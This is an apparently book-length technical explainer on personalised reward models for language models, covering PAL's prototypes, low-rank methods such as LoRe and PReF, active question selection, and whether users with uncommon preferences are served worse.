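A language model first turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers. PAL passes these numbers through a further function f, usually a small neural network, which gives the answer a position in a learned value space. PAL also learns K prototypes, p₁ to p_K, which are the ideal points of imaginary users. A real user's ideal point is a weighted average of them:

a = w₁p₁ + … + w_Kp_K

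No weight can be negative, and a user's weights add up to 1. Mathematicians call such an average a convex combination. In PAL-A, one of two variants, the chance that the user prefers answer y to answer z is

h(‖f(z) − f(a)‖² − ‖f(y) − f(a)‖²)

where h is the logistic function or a similar curve. This is the roll-call model again, except that the model also learns where the answers are.

Suppose the space has one dimension, f leaves positions unchanged, and the prototypes are at −1 and 3. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 put Ruth at 2. If she compares an answer at 1 with a more hedged one at 2, the squared distances are 1 and 0, so the logistic function gives her a 73 per cent chance of picking the more hedged answer. A standard loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual choice, which is 0.31 if Ruth picks the more hedged answer and 1.31 if she picks the other.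 Training adjusts f, the prototypes and all the users' weights to minimise the total loss.

For a new user, PAL freezes f and the prototypes and learns only the K weights. The weights add up to 1, so only K − 1 of them are free. With two prototypes, a single number locates each user, no matter how many dimensions the space has. PAL is then a one-dimensional model of people, like the scale for the 106th House, except that its ends are the two prototypes.

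### From distance to dot product

PAL-A gives a user the same ideal point for every prompt. In PAL-B, each prototype is a function that takes a prompt and returns a direction, and the user's own direction is the weighted average of these. The score of an answer is the dot product of the user's direction with the answer's position, which always lies on a sphere of radius 1. On such a sphere, as Massimino and Davenport pointed out, comparing dot products is equivalent to comparing distances. PAL-B is therefore an ideal point model and a low-rank model at once, and its score can be rewritten as

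user's score = w₁ × (prototype 1's score) + … + w_K × (prototype K's score)

If every prototype prefers one answer to another, the model therefore predicts that every user will too, whatever their weights.

Averaging directions can also cancel them out. If one prototype favours long answers and the other points in exactly the opposite direction, an equal mix of the two is the zero vector. Every answer then scores zero, and the model predicts a 50% chance for each answer in every comparison. Someone who wants medium-length answers and someone who clicks at random may both end up with equal weights.

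The dependence on prompts could help a user who wants hedged medical advice and blunt programming answers, but only if some prototype combines those preferences. If one prototype always favors hedging and the other always favors bluntness, no mix will suit this user, because the weights are the same for every prompt. The issue-adjusted model of Congress gave Ron Paul his own adjustment on each issue, whereas PAL-B's adjustments belong to the prototypes rather than to individual users.

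Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default. They got PAL-A to perform competitively in most settings, but warn that it may take more engineering work.

### Constructed tastes

The main experiment used Reddit posts, each with two machine-written summaries. The original annotators had chosen the better summary, but Chen and colleagues used a version of the data that replaces these choices with artificial preferences based on length. It keeps the ten annotators who had supplied the most data. Most of them always prefer the longer summary, and the rest always prefer the shorter one.

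PAL-B predicted 92.8 per cent of these annotators' held-out choices with two prototypes, but only 60.0 per cent with one. P-DPO, a rival method that trains a language model with a separate vector for each user, scored 91.1 per cent with about 19 times as many parameters.

To test new users, Chen and colleagues took 31 other annotators and randomly assigned 70 per cent of them to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones. Given ten answers from each, PAL-B reached 91.6 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent for P-DPO. This 36-point gap is the paper's most striking result, but PAL had ten answers from each new user, while P-DPO treats all new users alike. There was also very little to learn about each new user, because there were only two possible preferences and a single error-free answer reveals which one a user has.

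PAL-A, the variant that measures distance directly, scored 90.0 per cent with existing users. With new users it scored 73.4 per cent after ten answers and only 74.4 per cent after a hundred, which made it the weaker variant for placing newcomers. The experiment also can't show whether PAL detects a preference for a middle value, because nobody in the data wants a summary of medium length.

| Data | Differences between users | PAL | Compared with |
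|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, existing users | Constructed (longer or shorter) | 92.8% | 91.1% (P-DPO) |
| Reddit summaries, new users | Constructed (longer or shorter) | 91.6% | 55.3% (P-DPO) |
| Pick-a-Filter images | Constructed (red or blue tint) | 95.2% | 75.4% (one model for everyone) |
| Pick-a-Pic images | Real, but PAL used one prototype | 70.5% | 68.0% (PickScore) |

Pick-a-Pic contains real people's choices between AI-generated images. Its annotators followed written criteria and agreed on 94 per cent of the training pairs that more than one of them had judged. Chen and colleagues therefore used a single prototype, which gives every user the same scores. This version of PAL beat PickScore, a much larger reward model for images, but the result is not evidence about personalisation. To make Pick-a-Filter, Chen and colleagues added colour tints to the Pick-a-Pic images and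 assigned half of the users a preference for each tint.

In another test, each simulated user had one of up to six interests, such as art or mathematics. With enough answers, accuracy approached 100 per cent as K reached the true number of interests. PAL can therefore recover groups that researchers have built into the data, but none of these experiments tests whether it can recover differences that already exist among real users.

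### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove an upper limit on PAL-A's error. Suppose that N users make m comparisons each and that D numbers describe each answer. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss on new comparisons exceeds the best that K prototypes could achieve by at most

√((D² + KD + KN)/(Nm))

Once N is at least as large as D², this shrinks to √(K/m). The number of answers needed from each user then grows with K, which may be 2, instead of D, which may be in the thousands. For new users, the limit is

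√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m)

where the first term is the error in what PAL learned from existing users and the second is the error in the newcomer's weights.

The proof assumes that f is linear, that the two answers in each pair are drawn independently and uniformly from a sphere, and that the loss always lies between 0 and 1. The experiments used neural networks and real answers, and the usual logistic loss has no upper limit. The condition on N is also hard to meet. LLaMA represents each answer with 4,096 numbers, so D² is about 17 million, but the Reddit experiment trained on ten people. PAL may work with far fewer users than the theorem requires, as it did in that experiment, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

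A more important limitation for unusual users is that the theorem compares PAL with the best possible set of K prototypes. If no mix of K prototypes describes someone well, the benchmark includes the resulting error, so it doesn't count against PAL. The theorem also limits only the average error over users, so it could hold even if PAL serves a few of them badly.

### PAL with real users

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested PAL on real people's choices, along with VPL, which infers a user vector from a few earlier comparisons and feeds it into the reward model. The data came from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots.

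They kept only users with at least five comparisons and used a language model to select questions on which reasonable people might want different answers. They then dropped every pair on which five AI judges all picked the same answer. This left 131 Arena users, with a median of 7 comparisons each, and about 720 PRISM users, with a median of 22. They ran PAL-B with two prototypes and left the underlying language model unchanged during training.

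| Data and language model | PAL | VPL | Non-personalised reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, Llama 3B | 60.6% | 56.7% | 69.0% |
| Chatbot Arena, Llama 8B | 56.7% | 54.9% | 68.3% |
| PRISM, Llama 3B | 56.8% | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| PRISM, Llama 8B | 54.2% | 58.2% | 64.3% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. PAL was between 5 and 12 points less accurate here than a model that ignored who was choosing, whereas personalisation had raised its accuracy by more than 30 points on the relabelled Reddit data. Neither PAL nor VPL was clearly better on Chatbot Arena, where the margins of error are nearly 6 points either way, but VPL did better on PRISM with the larger language model.

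The comparison with the non-personalised model is not entirely fair. Ryan and colleagues trained that model on the unfiltered data, which contained many more comparisons, and also adjusted its language model. The filtering also removed the easiest pairs, which probably lowered every score.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) gives a fairer comparison, because most of its methods used the same numerical descriptions of the answers. Averaged over 20 random splits of the users, PAL scored 61.5 per cent on PRISM, and the non-personalised model scored 64.4 per cent. On the Reddit summaries with the annotators' original choices, PAL scored 66.5 per cent and the non-personalised model 68.1 per cent when existing users supplied 150 comparisons each. The non-personalised model still scored higher on both datasets, but by less than in the earlier test.

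*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran PAL's released code on those original Reddit choices. PAL scored about 57 per cent with OPT-350M, compared with 92.8 per cent on the constructed version with the same language model. The labels are probably not the only reason for the drop, because *PerSPL* used at most 150 comparisons from each existing user, whereas the original experiment had about 2,100. *PerSPL*'s non-personalised model scored 64.4 per cent, but it used a much larger language model.

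A fourth test, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), found that PAL performed close to chance, at 49 to 51 per cent. This result adds little, because the data contain only one question per user. PAL normally learns a user's weights from several comparisons, so the researchers had to adapt it to run the test.

PAL shouldn't have to do worse than a non-personalised model of the same form, because that model is PAL with identical prototypes, which give everybody the same scores. The lost accuracy must come from the training or the data. One likely cause is that PAL fits weights to chance patterns in a handful of answers. Another is that the users differed too little for personalisation to help. The Reddit annotators, for example, worked from a rubric, and the researchers who hired them kept only annotators who agreed with the researchers often enough. Despite the re-tests,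 PAL may still help people who strongly disagree with each other, but the evidence that it does comes from artificially constructed tastes.

### Ruth at the edge

Suppose PAL's existing users all lie between −1 and 1, and training has put its two prototypes at −1 and 1. A new user, Ruth, has an ideal point of 2. Her weights can't be negative, so PAL can't place her farther right than 1. In comparison B from the first example, between answers at 1 and 2, she has a 69 per cent chance of choosing the more hedged answer. A user at 1 has a 31 per cent chance, so PAL would usually predict Ruth's choice incorrectly.

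Unlike shrinkage, this error doesn't fade as Ruth answers more questions, because the prototypes are frozen. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to new users outside the region the prototypes span. They suggest continuing to learn prototypes as people join, but leave this to future work.

The constraint is exact in PAL-B and in the linear version of PAL-A that the theorem covers. In the neural-network version of PAL-A, the model mixes the prototypes before applying f. Since f can bend a straight line, the users' final positions may lie on a curve that leaves the region between the mapped prototypes. Their range is still limited, but it is harder to say which users fall outside it.

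During training, extreme users can pull a prototype outwards until the region includes them. Their pull depends on their share of the total loss, so a few among thousands may have little effect. The paper's simulations show what can happen with too few prototypes. With three true prototypes and K set to 2, PAL found two and missed the third. In another simulation, where each user matched one prototype exactly, one learned prototype landed roughly midway between two true ones. Accuracy in a version of that simulation was 72 per cent with one prototype, 84 per cent with two and 91 per cent with three. A developer who tried only K = 2 might find 84 per cent respectable and not suspect that the model had merged two groups.

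Data from existing users may also not be enough to determine where the edge is. Prototypes at −1 and 3 can represent everyone between −1 and 2 exactly, and so can prototypes at −2 and 2. Tomas, at 0.5, has a weight of 0.375 on the right-hand prototype in the first case and 0.625 in the second, and his predicted choices are the same in both. But only the first pair can represent a new user at 2.5. Roll-call models have the same identification problem, but here the arbitrary choice between pairs limits which new users the model can represent.

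It is also a reason not to treat weights as group membership. The project page for *PAL* presents the prototypes as what subgroups of people share, for example because of similar demographics. But Tomas's weight of 0.625 doesn't measure how far he belongs to such a subgroup, because his choices are also compatible with a weight of 0.375.

PAL has no equivalent of the corrections that researchers developed for the Squad and for unpredictable senators. Chen and colleagues note that h could differ between users, letting some be less predictable than others, but they train with the same loss function for everyone. A single surprising answer can therefore outweigh many expected ones, as the Squad's nay votes did.

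### Choosing K and noticing a bad fit

Chen and colleagues propose choosing K by cross-validation, which tests each value on hidden answers. In the Reddit experiment they set K to 2, which matched the two tastes in the data. Ryan and colleagues kept this value for real users, although they tuned another of PAL's settings. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) also used two prototypes, the official default. A value that suited a dataset with two constructed groups has thus become the standard setting for people, even though nobody knows how many groups they form.

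Cross-validation would be an improvement, but it may reject a prototype that helps only a few users, just as it may reject a dimension that rarely comes up.

A developer can't tell from the weights alone that a user fits badly, because the weights are always positive and add up to 1, whether or not any mix of prototypes describes the person. A weight close to 1 could belong to someone who matches a prototype perfectly or to someone like Ruth, who is well beyond it. To tell these two cases apart, the developer has to hide some of each user's answers and check how well PAL predicts the hidden answers.

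That check would work well on data like the relabelled Reddit summaries. If PAL is right 90 per cent of the time for a typical user, it will predict at least eight of ten hidden answers correctly for 93 per cent of such users. If it can only guess a user's choices, it will get at least eight right about 5 per cent of the time. But in tests by Ryan and colleagues with real users, PAL's typical accuracy was at most about 60 per cent. Telling 60 per cent accuracy from guessing, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way, takes about 265 hidden answers from each person, and the median Arena user in those tests had made seven comparisons in total.

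## Low-rank reward models: how many components, and how many answers from each user

PAL-B scores an answer by adding up its prototypes' scores with the user's weights. A simpler family of low-rank reward models replaces the prototypes with shared components and does without ideal points:

score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Bφ_B

Here φ₁ to φ_B are the answer's scores on the components, and w₁ to w_B are the user's weights. Suppose the components are caution and brevity. One answer scores 2 for caution and 1 for brevity, and another scores 1 and 3. A user who weights caution at 1 and brevity at 0.2 scores the answers at 2.2 and 1.6, so the logistic function gives a 65 per cent chance of picking the first. A user with these weights swapped has a 14 per cent chance of picking it.

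Three groups proposed this model at about the same time. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) calls it low-rank reward modelling. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) calls its version PReF. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) calls the components reward features.

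Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an earlier approach without fixed components. A network infers each user's vector directly from their past comparisons, so nothing has to be fitted for a new user. This is convenient but may also be a weakness. When Bose and colleagues gave VPL more comparisons from each new user, its vectors barely changed and its accuracy hardly improved.

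### Learning the components

In LoRe, a language model represents each prompt and answer as 4,096 numbers, and each component is a weighted sum of those numbers. Bose and colleagues fit the components together with each existing user's weights on them, to make the users' actual choices as probable as possible. With ten components and 643 existing users, they fit about 47,000 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the version of PAL they tested. For a new user, they fit only that user's weights, as PAL does.

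Shenfeld and colleagues found that fitting the components and weights together from a random start gave unstable results. They instead arrange the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. They get starting values from singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table. They then refine the components and weights together, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty limits the scale of the weights, but rotating a weight vector doesn't change its length, so the components can still rotate like the axes of a two-dimensional map of Congress.

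Barreto and colleagues replace the last layer of a small language model with one output per component, then train the whole model on choices labelled with the rater who made them.

LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, like PAL's. The other two models allow negative weights, so a single formality component can describe both people who like formal answers and people who dislike them. In these two models, the size of the weights also reflects how predictable a user is. Halving all of someone's weights halves every score difference, which has the same effect as doubling a senator's error spread s.

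### Six components or thirty-two

Bose and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 components and chose the number by cross-validation, but they don't report the number they chose. Shenfeld and colleagues found that adding components beyond six improved accuracy very little on PRISM when each new user gave 40 answers. The scree plot bent at about six components too, so they suggest using the bend as a quick way to choose the number.

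These results don't establish that people's tastes differ in six ways. The best number of components depends partly on how many questions people will answer, because each component adds a weight that the user's 40 answers have to determine. The choices also came from GPT-4o, which played 1,500 PRISM participants based on their profiles. The bend may therefore reflect how many distinctions GPT-4o makes between profiles, and real people may differ in other ways.

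Barreto and colleagues knew the true number of criteria because they simulated the users. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 features of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 different users. Accuracy hardly fell as disagreement between users increased if the model had at least 32 components, more than twice the number of criteria. The number of components that predicts well is therefore a poor guide to the number of criteria people use. They also warn that a model with too many components could become a collection of separate reward models, one for each rater, and be of little use for new users.

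### Accuracy from a few answers

The table gives results for new users. The figures in brackets are for a non-personalised model trained on the same data. PReF's percentages show how often the user, or a language model playing the user, preferred a personalised answer to a default one, so they aren't comparable with the others.

| Method | Source of the components | Number of components | Answers from each new user | Simulated users | Real users |
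|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Fitted jointly with users' weights | Cross-validated from 2 to 50 | 9 simulated; about 4 or 50 real | 93–96% (86–93%) | PRISM, 4 answers: 71% (61%); Reddit, 50 answers: 66–67% (60–64%) |
| PReF | SVD, then joint fitting | 6 for PRISM, 8 for simulated traits | 5 or 10 simulated; 15 real | 77% with 5 answers, 80% with 10 | 67% |
| Reward features | Language model trained on choices labelled by rater | 32 in the main comparisons | 10 to 50 | About 70% with 10 answers | Not tested on individuals |
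| VPL, as tested by Bose and colleagues | None; a network produces the user vector | Does not apply | Same as LoRe | 84–93% (86–93%) | PRISM: 58% (61%); Reddit: 62–63% (60–64%) |

LoRe's results with simulated users are weak evidence about real ones. Bose and colleagues modelled each simulated user's preferences as a weighted mix of scores from ten existing reward models. A low-rank model with ten components can describe such users exactly if it can learn the ten scores from the text. Each comparison also paired the user's favourite of eight answers with their least favourite, which made the choices unusually easy to predict.

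LoRe's 71 per cent accuracy on PRISM is more surprising, because it comes from fewer than four comparisons per new user, on data where PAL and other personalised models have done worse than a non-personalised one. Accuracy rose as new users gave more answers, so their individual weights do help. But some of the ten-point gain may come from better training on a small dataset, as the Reddit results suggest. There, LoRe's lead over the non-personalised model shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when the number of comparisons from each existing user rose from 100 to 150, mostly because the non-personalised model improved. For PRISM, LoRe was trained on about 2,500 comparisons, between the Reddit totals of 2,000 and 3,000. Giving every new user the existing users' average weights would show how much of the gain comes from personalisation.

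Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons to set their weights, then 15 more between a default GPT-4o answer and a personalised revision of it. The volunteers preferred the revision 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval from 57 to 77. The components came from simulated users, so it is encouraging that they worked for people at all. However, the volunteers might have liked some of the revisions even if they had been personalised for someone else, so a stricter test would compare each volunteer's revision with one made for another person.

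Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a reward model on one simulated user's choices alone, which needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. Learning from other people therefore greatly reduces the number of comparisons a user must answer when users share a structure, as these did by design. On the same kind of simulated data, PReF scored 83 per cent after ten answers, VPL 80 and PAL 59. Shenfeld and colleagues call these figures win rates in one place and a measure of predictive accuracy in another.

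Barreto and colleagues' method performed about as well as VPL on existing users, at 61.6 and 61.5 per cent respectively. They also showed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten of a simulated user's choices and asked them to predict another. Both did no better than chance, though newer models may do better.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and storing a single value with no measure of uncertainty. Estimating weights in isolation matters most when a user has given few answers. PReF's penalty pulls a new user's weights towards zero, where the model gives both options in every comparison an equal chance of being preferred. Ordinary shrinkage would pull the weights towards the population average, so predictions for someone who had answered only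 two questions would still draw on what most people agree on.

### More raters or more answers

A developer who can pay for 1,000 comparisons has to decide how many people to ask. Barreto and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its average loss across the whole population. The bound approaches zero as the number of raters grows, but if that number is fixed, the bound stays above zero even if each rater makes infinitely many comparisons.

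For the same total number of comparisons, sampling more people gives a more precise estimate of a model's average loss. Suppose the variance of the loss is 0.05 across one person's comparisons and 0.01 across people's averages. If ten people make 100 comparisons each, the standard error of the average loss is 0.032. If 1,000 people make one comparison each, it is 0.008, because differences between people average out over a larger group.

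The limit is lowest with one comparison per rater, but that is too few for a low-rank model. One choice can't determine a rater's weights, and the model could fit that choice perfectly by adjusting those weights alone. Developers need enough answers from each rater to estimate the weights. After that, they should usually recruit more raters.

### Choosing the next question

PReF chooses each pair of responses to show a user based on the user's earlier choices, much as computerised exams often choose each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. It tracks how uncertain each combination of the user's weights is, then generates two responses that differ as much as possible along the most uncertain combination.

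Suppose the variance of a new user's weights on caution and brevity starts at 1 for each. The user then makes eight choices between answers that differ by 1 in caution and not at all in brevity, and each choice is about equally likely to go either way. Each choice adds 0.25 to the precision (1 divided by the variance) of the caution weight, so eight choices raise the precision from 1 to 3 and reduce the variance to 0.33. PReF then selects a question about brevity, because it would reduce the variance of the brevity weight from 1 to 0.8, while a ninth question about caution would reduce the variance of the caution weight only from 0.33 to 0.31.

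In an experiment with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes that robots similarly detect the features that earlier teaching left undetermined and direct a person's attention to them.

PReF's rule doesn't account for how predictable the user's answer already is, whereas adaptive exams usually do. If one answer has a 95 per cent predicted chance of being chosen, the user's choice adds only about 0.05 to the precision, compared with 0.25 when both answers are equally likely. Exams avoid this by matching a question's difficulty to the candidate's estimated ability.

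In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to skip questions that a user's past choices have already answered. An automatic evaluator scores each answer for correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality. When a user chooses between two answers, the differences in the answers' scores show which trade-off the user accepted. All the trade-offs that follow from these choices form a cone in the five-dimensional space of scores.

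Suppose answers differ only in correctness and clarity, and a user has once given up 0.1 points of clarity to gain 0.2 of correctness, and once given up 0.1 of correctness to gain 0.2 of clarity. If the user weighs the two qualities consistently, neither can count more than twice as much as the other. An answer with 0.4 more correctness and 0.1 less clarity than another is then better under any weights that fit the earlier choices, so there is no need to ask the user to compare them. An answer with 0.3 more correctness and 0.2 less clarity is better if the two qualities count equally but worse if clarity counts twice as much, so that comparison is worth asking about.

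Zhang and colleagues first remove answers that are clearly worse than another candidate by this test. From the rest, they choose the pair on which the remaining possible weights disagree most. They used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter model, with the language model Kimi-K3 in place of a human user. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, the trained model won 60.7 per cent of its comparisons, against 59.0 per cent for ordinary training with the same number of questions. Without either step, the gain disappeared. In a separate test with three other language models as users, the lead over the best rival was only 0.1 to 1.3 points.

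No people took part, and the method can't represent a preference outside its five dimensions. It also discards a choice as noise if all the current rules contradict it strongly enough. If a developer took the starting rules from other people, the method might discard the first choices of someone with an uncommon taste. Zhang and colleagues took their starting rules from the same simulated user, so this is an inference from the procedure.

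### When almost all users are alike

Even well-chosen questions can't help if the shared components are wrong, and a system can learn a component only from people who care about it. Kang studies this problem in the low-rank model. In each round, a random user from a fixed group asks something and chooses among several answers. The system then re-estimates the components and everyone's weights. Its loss is the difference, on the user's true scale, between the best answer for that user and the answer the system ranks first.

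Kang's condition on user diversity holds if the users' weights together span the component space. If every user instead has a weight of 1 on caution and 0 on brevity, an error in the brevity component doesn't affect anyone's choices, so no one can detect it from the data.

Kang presents the diversity condition as necessary and sufficient for the total loss to stay bounded. Without it, the loss would grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

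The proof that diversity is necessary looks weaker than the proof that it is sufficient. If nobody cares about brevity, an error in the brevity component can't change anybody's best answer, so it causes no loss. Kang's assumed gap between each user's best and second-best answers also makes very small errors harmless. Under these assumptions, any error that gives a user a worse answer should also be detectable from users' choices. Kang's theorem for fixed datasets guarantees fast learning without requiring diversity. The condition therefore seems to hold automatically, so the logarithmic growth would never occur.

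The greater risk is to new users, whom the theorem doesn't cover. If 1,000 users don't care about brevity, a system can serve them well even when its brevity component is meaningless. But if the next user does care about brevity, the system will describe that person with a component that measures something else. As with PAL's frozen prototypes, more answers from the new user won't correct the error.

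If ten of the 1,000 users care about brevity, the system can learn the brevity component, but only 1 per cent of the comparisons help it do so. Kang's upper bound on the total loss grows roughly as the inverse square of the relevant signal's strength. Making these users ten times rarer could therefore raise the bound about a hundredfold, although the system may learn faster than the bound suggests.

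A bounded loss can also take a long time to level off. Kang simulated ten users with varied weights on ten components, once for each of three settings. The last wrong recommendation came after 102,781 rounds in the quickest run, which is more than 10,000 comparisons per user, and after 379,720 in the slowest. All the simulated populations were diverse, so these runs don't test what happens when users are alike.

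### Users without a common agenda

Senators vote on the same bills, so when two of them vote differently, the bill can't explain the difference. But chatbot users mostly write their own prompts. Suppose Ines asks only about programming and always picks the blunter answer, while Ruth asks only about medicine and always picks the more hedged one. They may have different tastes, or they may both like blunt programming advice and hedged medical advice. We can't tell which from their choices.

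PRISM's participants held their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't use its original choices for their method, which needs several people to judge the same pair. If no two users share a pair, each column of the table contains only one choice, and SVD finds a separate pattern for each user and nothing they have in common.

This is why Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate the participants. They collected about 110,000 choices, from 50 simulated users on each pair. Even so, they filled only about 3 per cent of the table, compared with 94 per cent for the 106th House. They describe a large dataset of real people's overlapping choices as an important goal for future work.

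LoRe can use PRISM's original choices because it calculates each pair's discriminations from the text of the two answers, rather than estimating separate parameters for each pair. This also lets it predict choices between answers that nobody has compared before, whereas an ordinary roll-call model can't predict anything about a new bill until somebody votes on it.

Comparing the users then depends entirely on how the model represents text. Ines's and Ruth's choices can be compared if blunt programming answers and blunt medical answers get similar scores on some component. But if the component mixes bluntness with technical vocabulary, a difference in topic may be treated as a difference in taste. Collecting more choices from Ines about programming and from Ruth about medicine wouldn't help detect this error.

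Barreto and colleagues found some evidence that the representation matters. They trained a reward model without distinguishing between raters, then adapted only its last layer to each new user. With ten answers per user, the adapted model did no better than the original. They conclude that a representation learned from pooled choices misses what distinguishes people. Another possible reason is that the last layer has far more weights than ten answers can determine.

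A developer could reduce the problem by showing every new user the same few pairs on different topics. Test designers also use common questions to make different exams comparable. A system that chose every question adaptively would give users different pairs, so it would be safer to start with the common pairs and adapt the questions after that.

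## Users with uncommon preferences: tests of who is served worse

Researchers have to score users separately to find out whether a personalised reward model serves people with uncommon preferences worse. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) did this in *PAFO* for three personalised methods on two datasets. All three were less accurate for users whose preferences few others shared.

One method, VPL, infers a user vector from past comparisons. Another, group preference optimisation (GPO), also predicts a user's next choice from earlier ones. The third, P-RLHF, learns a vector for each user and feeds it into the language model along with the text. All the users were simulated.

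### Counting who agrees

For the first dataset, Personal-LLM, Zhao and colleagues simulated 100 users as in LoRe's tests, by mixing ten reward models' scores and pairing each user's favourite answer with their least favourite. Each user supplied 20 comparisons for training and 20 for testing. Here the random mix put almost all of a user's weight on one reward model, so each user's preferences closely followed that model's scores.

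A user's support is the share of the other users who would make the same choice, averaged over the user's choices. If 30 of the other 99 users agree with one choice and 50 agree with another, support over those two choices is 80/198, or about 40 per cent. The 15 users with the lowest support formed the minority.

The second dataset, DSP, offers answers in five styles, and each of 500 simulated users always prefers the same one. Support here is the share of users with the same favourite. Academic answers are the favourite of 60 per cent of users, business answers of 25 per cent, and literary, entertaining and ordinary answers of 5 per cent each. Users who prefer one of the last three form the minority.

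| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF, minority weighted more heavily | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| P-RLHF, then trained on the minority alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
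| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On the Personal-LLM dataset, VPL and GPO were even less accurate for minority users than the non-personalised model was, although personalisation is meant to help people who disagree with the majority. On the same dataset, a 10-point drop in a user's support was associated with an accuracy drop of about 7 points for VPL, 8 for GPO and 5 for P-RLHF.

Several of the minority figures are well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Each DSP comparison pairs a user's favourite style with another chosen at random. A model that always ranked academic answers first and business answers second would get half of the minority's comparisons wrong because of that ranking. It would get about half of the rest right, for an accuracy of 25 per cent. VPL and GPO came close to this, so they were mostly predicting the majority's taste for everyone.

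Every simulated user gave the same number of answers, so the gap can't be due to unusual users giving fewer. Twenty answers were also enough to learn something about these users, since P-RLHF did far better than VPL and GPO with the same data.

### Training a specialist for each group

PAFO is Zhao and colleagues' attempt to close the gap. It starts with P-RLHF and adds a few of the user's past choices to the model's input. Training then has three stages:

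1. Train one model on everybody's comparisons. The majority dominates these data, so this model becomes the majority's teacher.
2. Copy that model for each minority group and continue training the copy on that group's comparisons alone. Each copy becomes its group's teacher.
3. Start a final model, the student, as a copy of one of the minority teachers, and train it on everybody's comparisons. For each comparison, the teacher for that user's group supplies a probability for the student to match. A second term in the loss rewards the student for predicting the user's actual choice.

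Suppose the teacher for literary users gives a poetic answer an 80 per cent chance of being chosen over a plain one, and the teacher for the academic majority gives it 30 per cent. The student learns to predict 80 per cent for a literary user and 30 per cent for an academic one. Its inputs are the user's vector and history, without a group label, so the developer needs the labels only during training.

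PAFO was more accurate than P-RLHF for both groups on both datasets. However, the Personal-LLM minority supplied only 300 test comparisons. PAFO predicted 14 more of them correctly than P-RLHF did, and just five more than the simpler remedy of weighting the minority more heavily. The DSP minority supplied 1,500, so PAFO's lead of almost five percentage points over P-RLHF there is more convincing.

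The minority teachers did much better for their own groups, at 86.7 and 82.7 per cent. PAFO achieved only 29 per cent of the teachers' improvement over P-RLHF on Personal-LLM and 37 per cent on DSP. The data therefore contained much more information about the minority than the student retained. But the teachers can't replace the student, because their further training made them far worse for everyone else.

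This study would be hard to repeat with real users. Zhao and colleagues could calculate support because they knew what every simulated user would choose in any comparison. Real users rarely judge the same answers, so a developer would have to estimate how many people agree with a user, perhaps using the model being tested.

### When a model draws its own groups

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the PAFO result, using data from real people. Its reward model writes a description of what a user probably wants, turns it into weighted criteria and scores each answer against them. To check whether the model was less accurate for minorities, the researchers sorted the PRISM data into groups and compared two averages. Accuracy was 65.32 per cent when every comparison counted equally and 65.21 per cent when every group counted equally. The groups ranged from 18 to 930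 comparisons, so the second figure would have been clearly lower if accuracy had been much worse for small groups.

The groups came from the model's own descriptions, though, which the k-means algorithm clustered by similarity. If the model misses an unusual preference, it generates an ordinary description, and that user's comparisons end up in an ordinary cluster. Suppose a cluster has 150 comparisons, ten of them from a user whose choices the model predicts correctly only 30 per cent of the time. If it is right on 67 per cent of the others, the cluster's accuracy is still 64.5 per cent. The model also generates a new description for each prompt, so one person's comparisons may be spread over several clusters.

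Accuracy on individual clusters ranged from 58 to 75 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the model were equally accurate on all clusters, chance would still produce at least that much variation at these cluster sizes. The result is therefore good evidence that accuracy doesn't depend on which cluster a comparison falls into, but not that accuracy is equal across people.

Grouping users differently can give a different result. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) groups users by their dominant values and reports that model answers matched the values of its "Personal Focus" group less well than those of other users. That gap may depend more on the kind of value than on how many people hold it.

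Scoring each person separately avoids the problem of choosing groups, but some people will score low by chance. *One Adapts to Any* reports that its method was right 64.9 per cent of the time for new PRISM users, but only 37.9 per cent of the time for the worst-served tenth. The researchers chose that tenth by its test scores, so it includes people who were merely unlucky. If every user had a 65 per cent chance on each of ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37 per cent. A fairer test would use half of each user's test answers to identify the worst-served users and the other half to score them.

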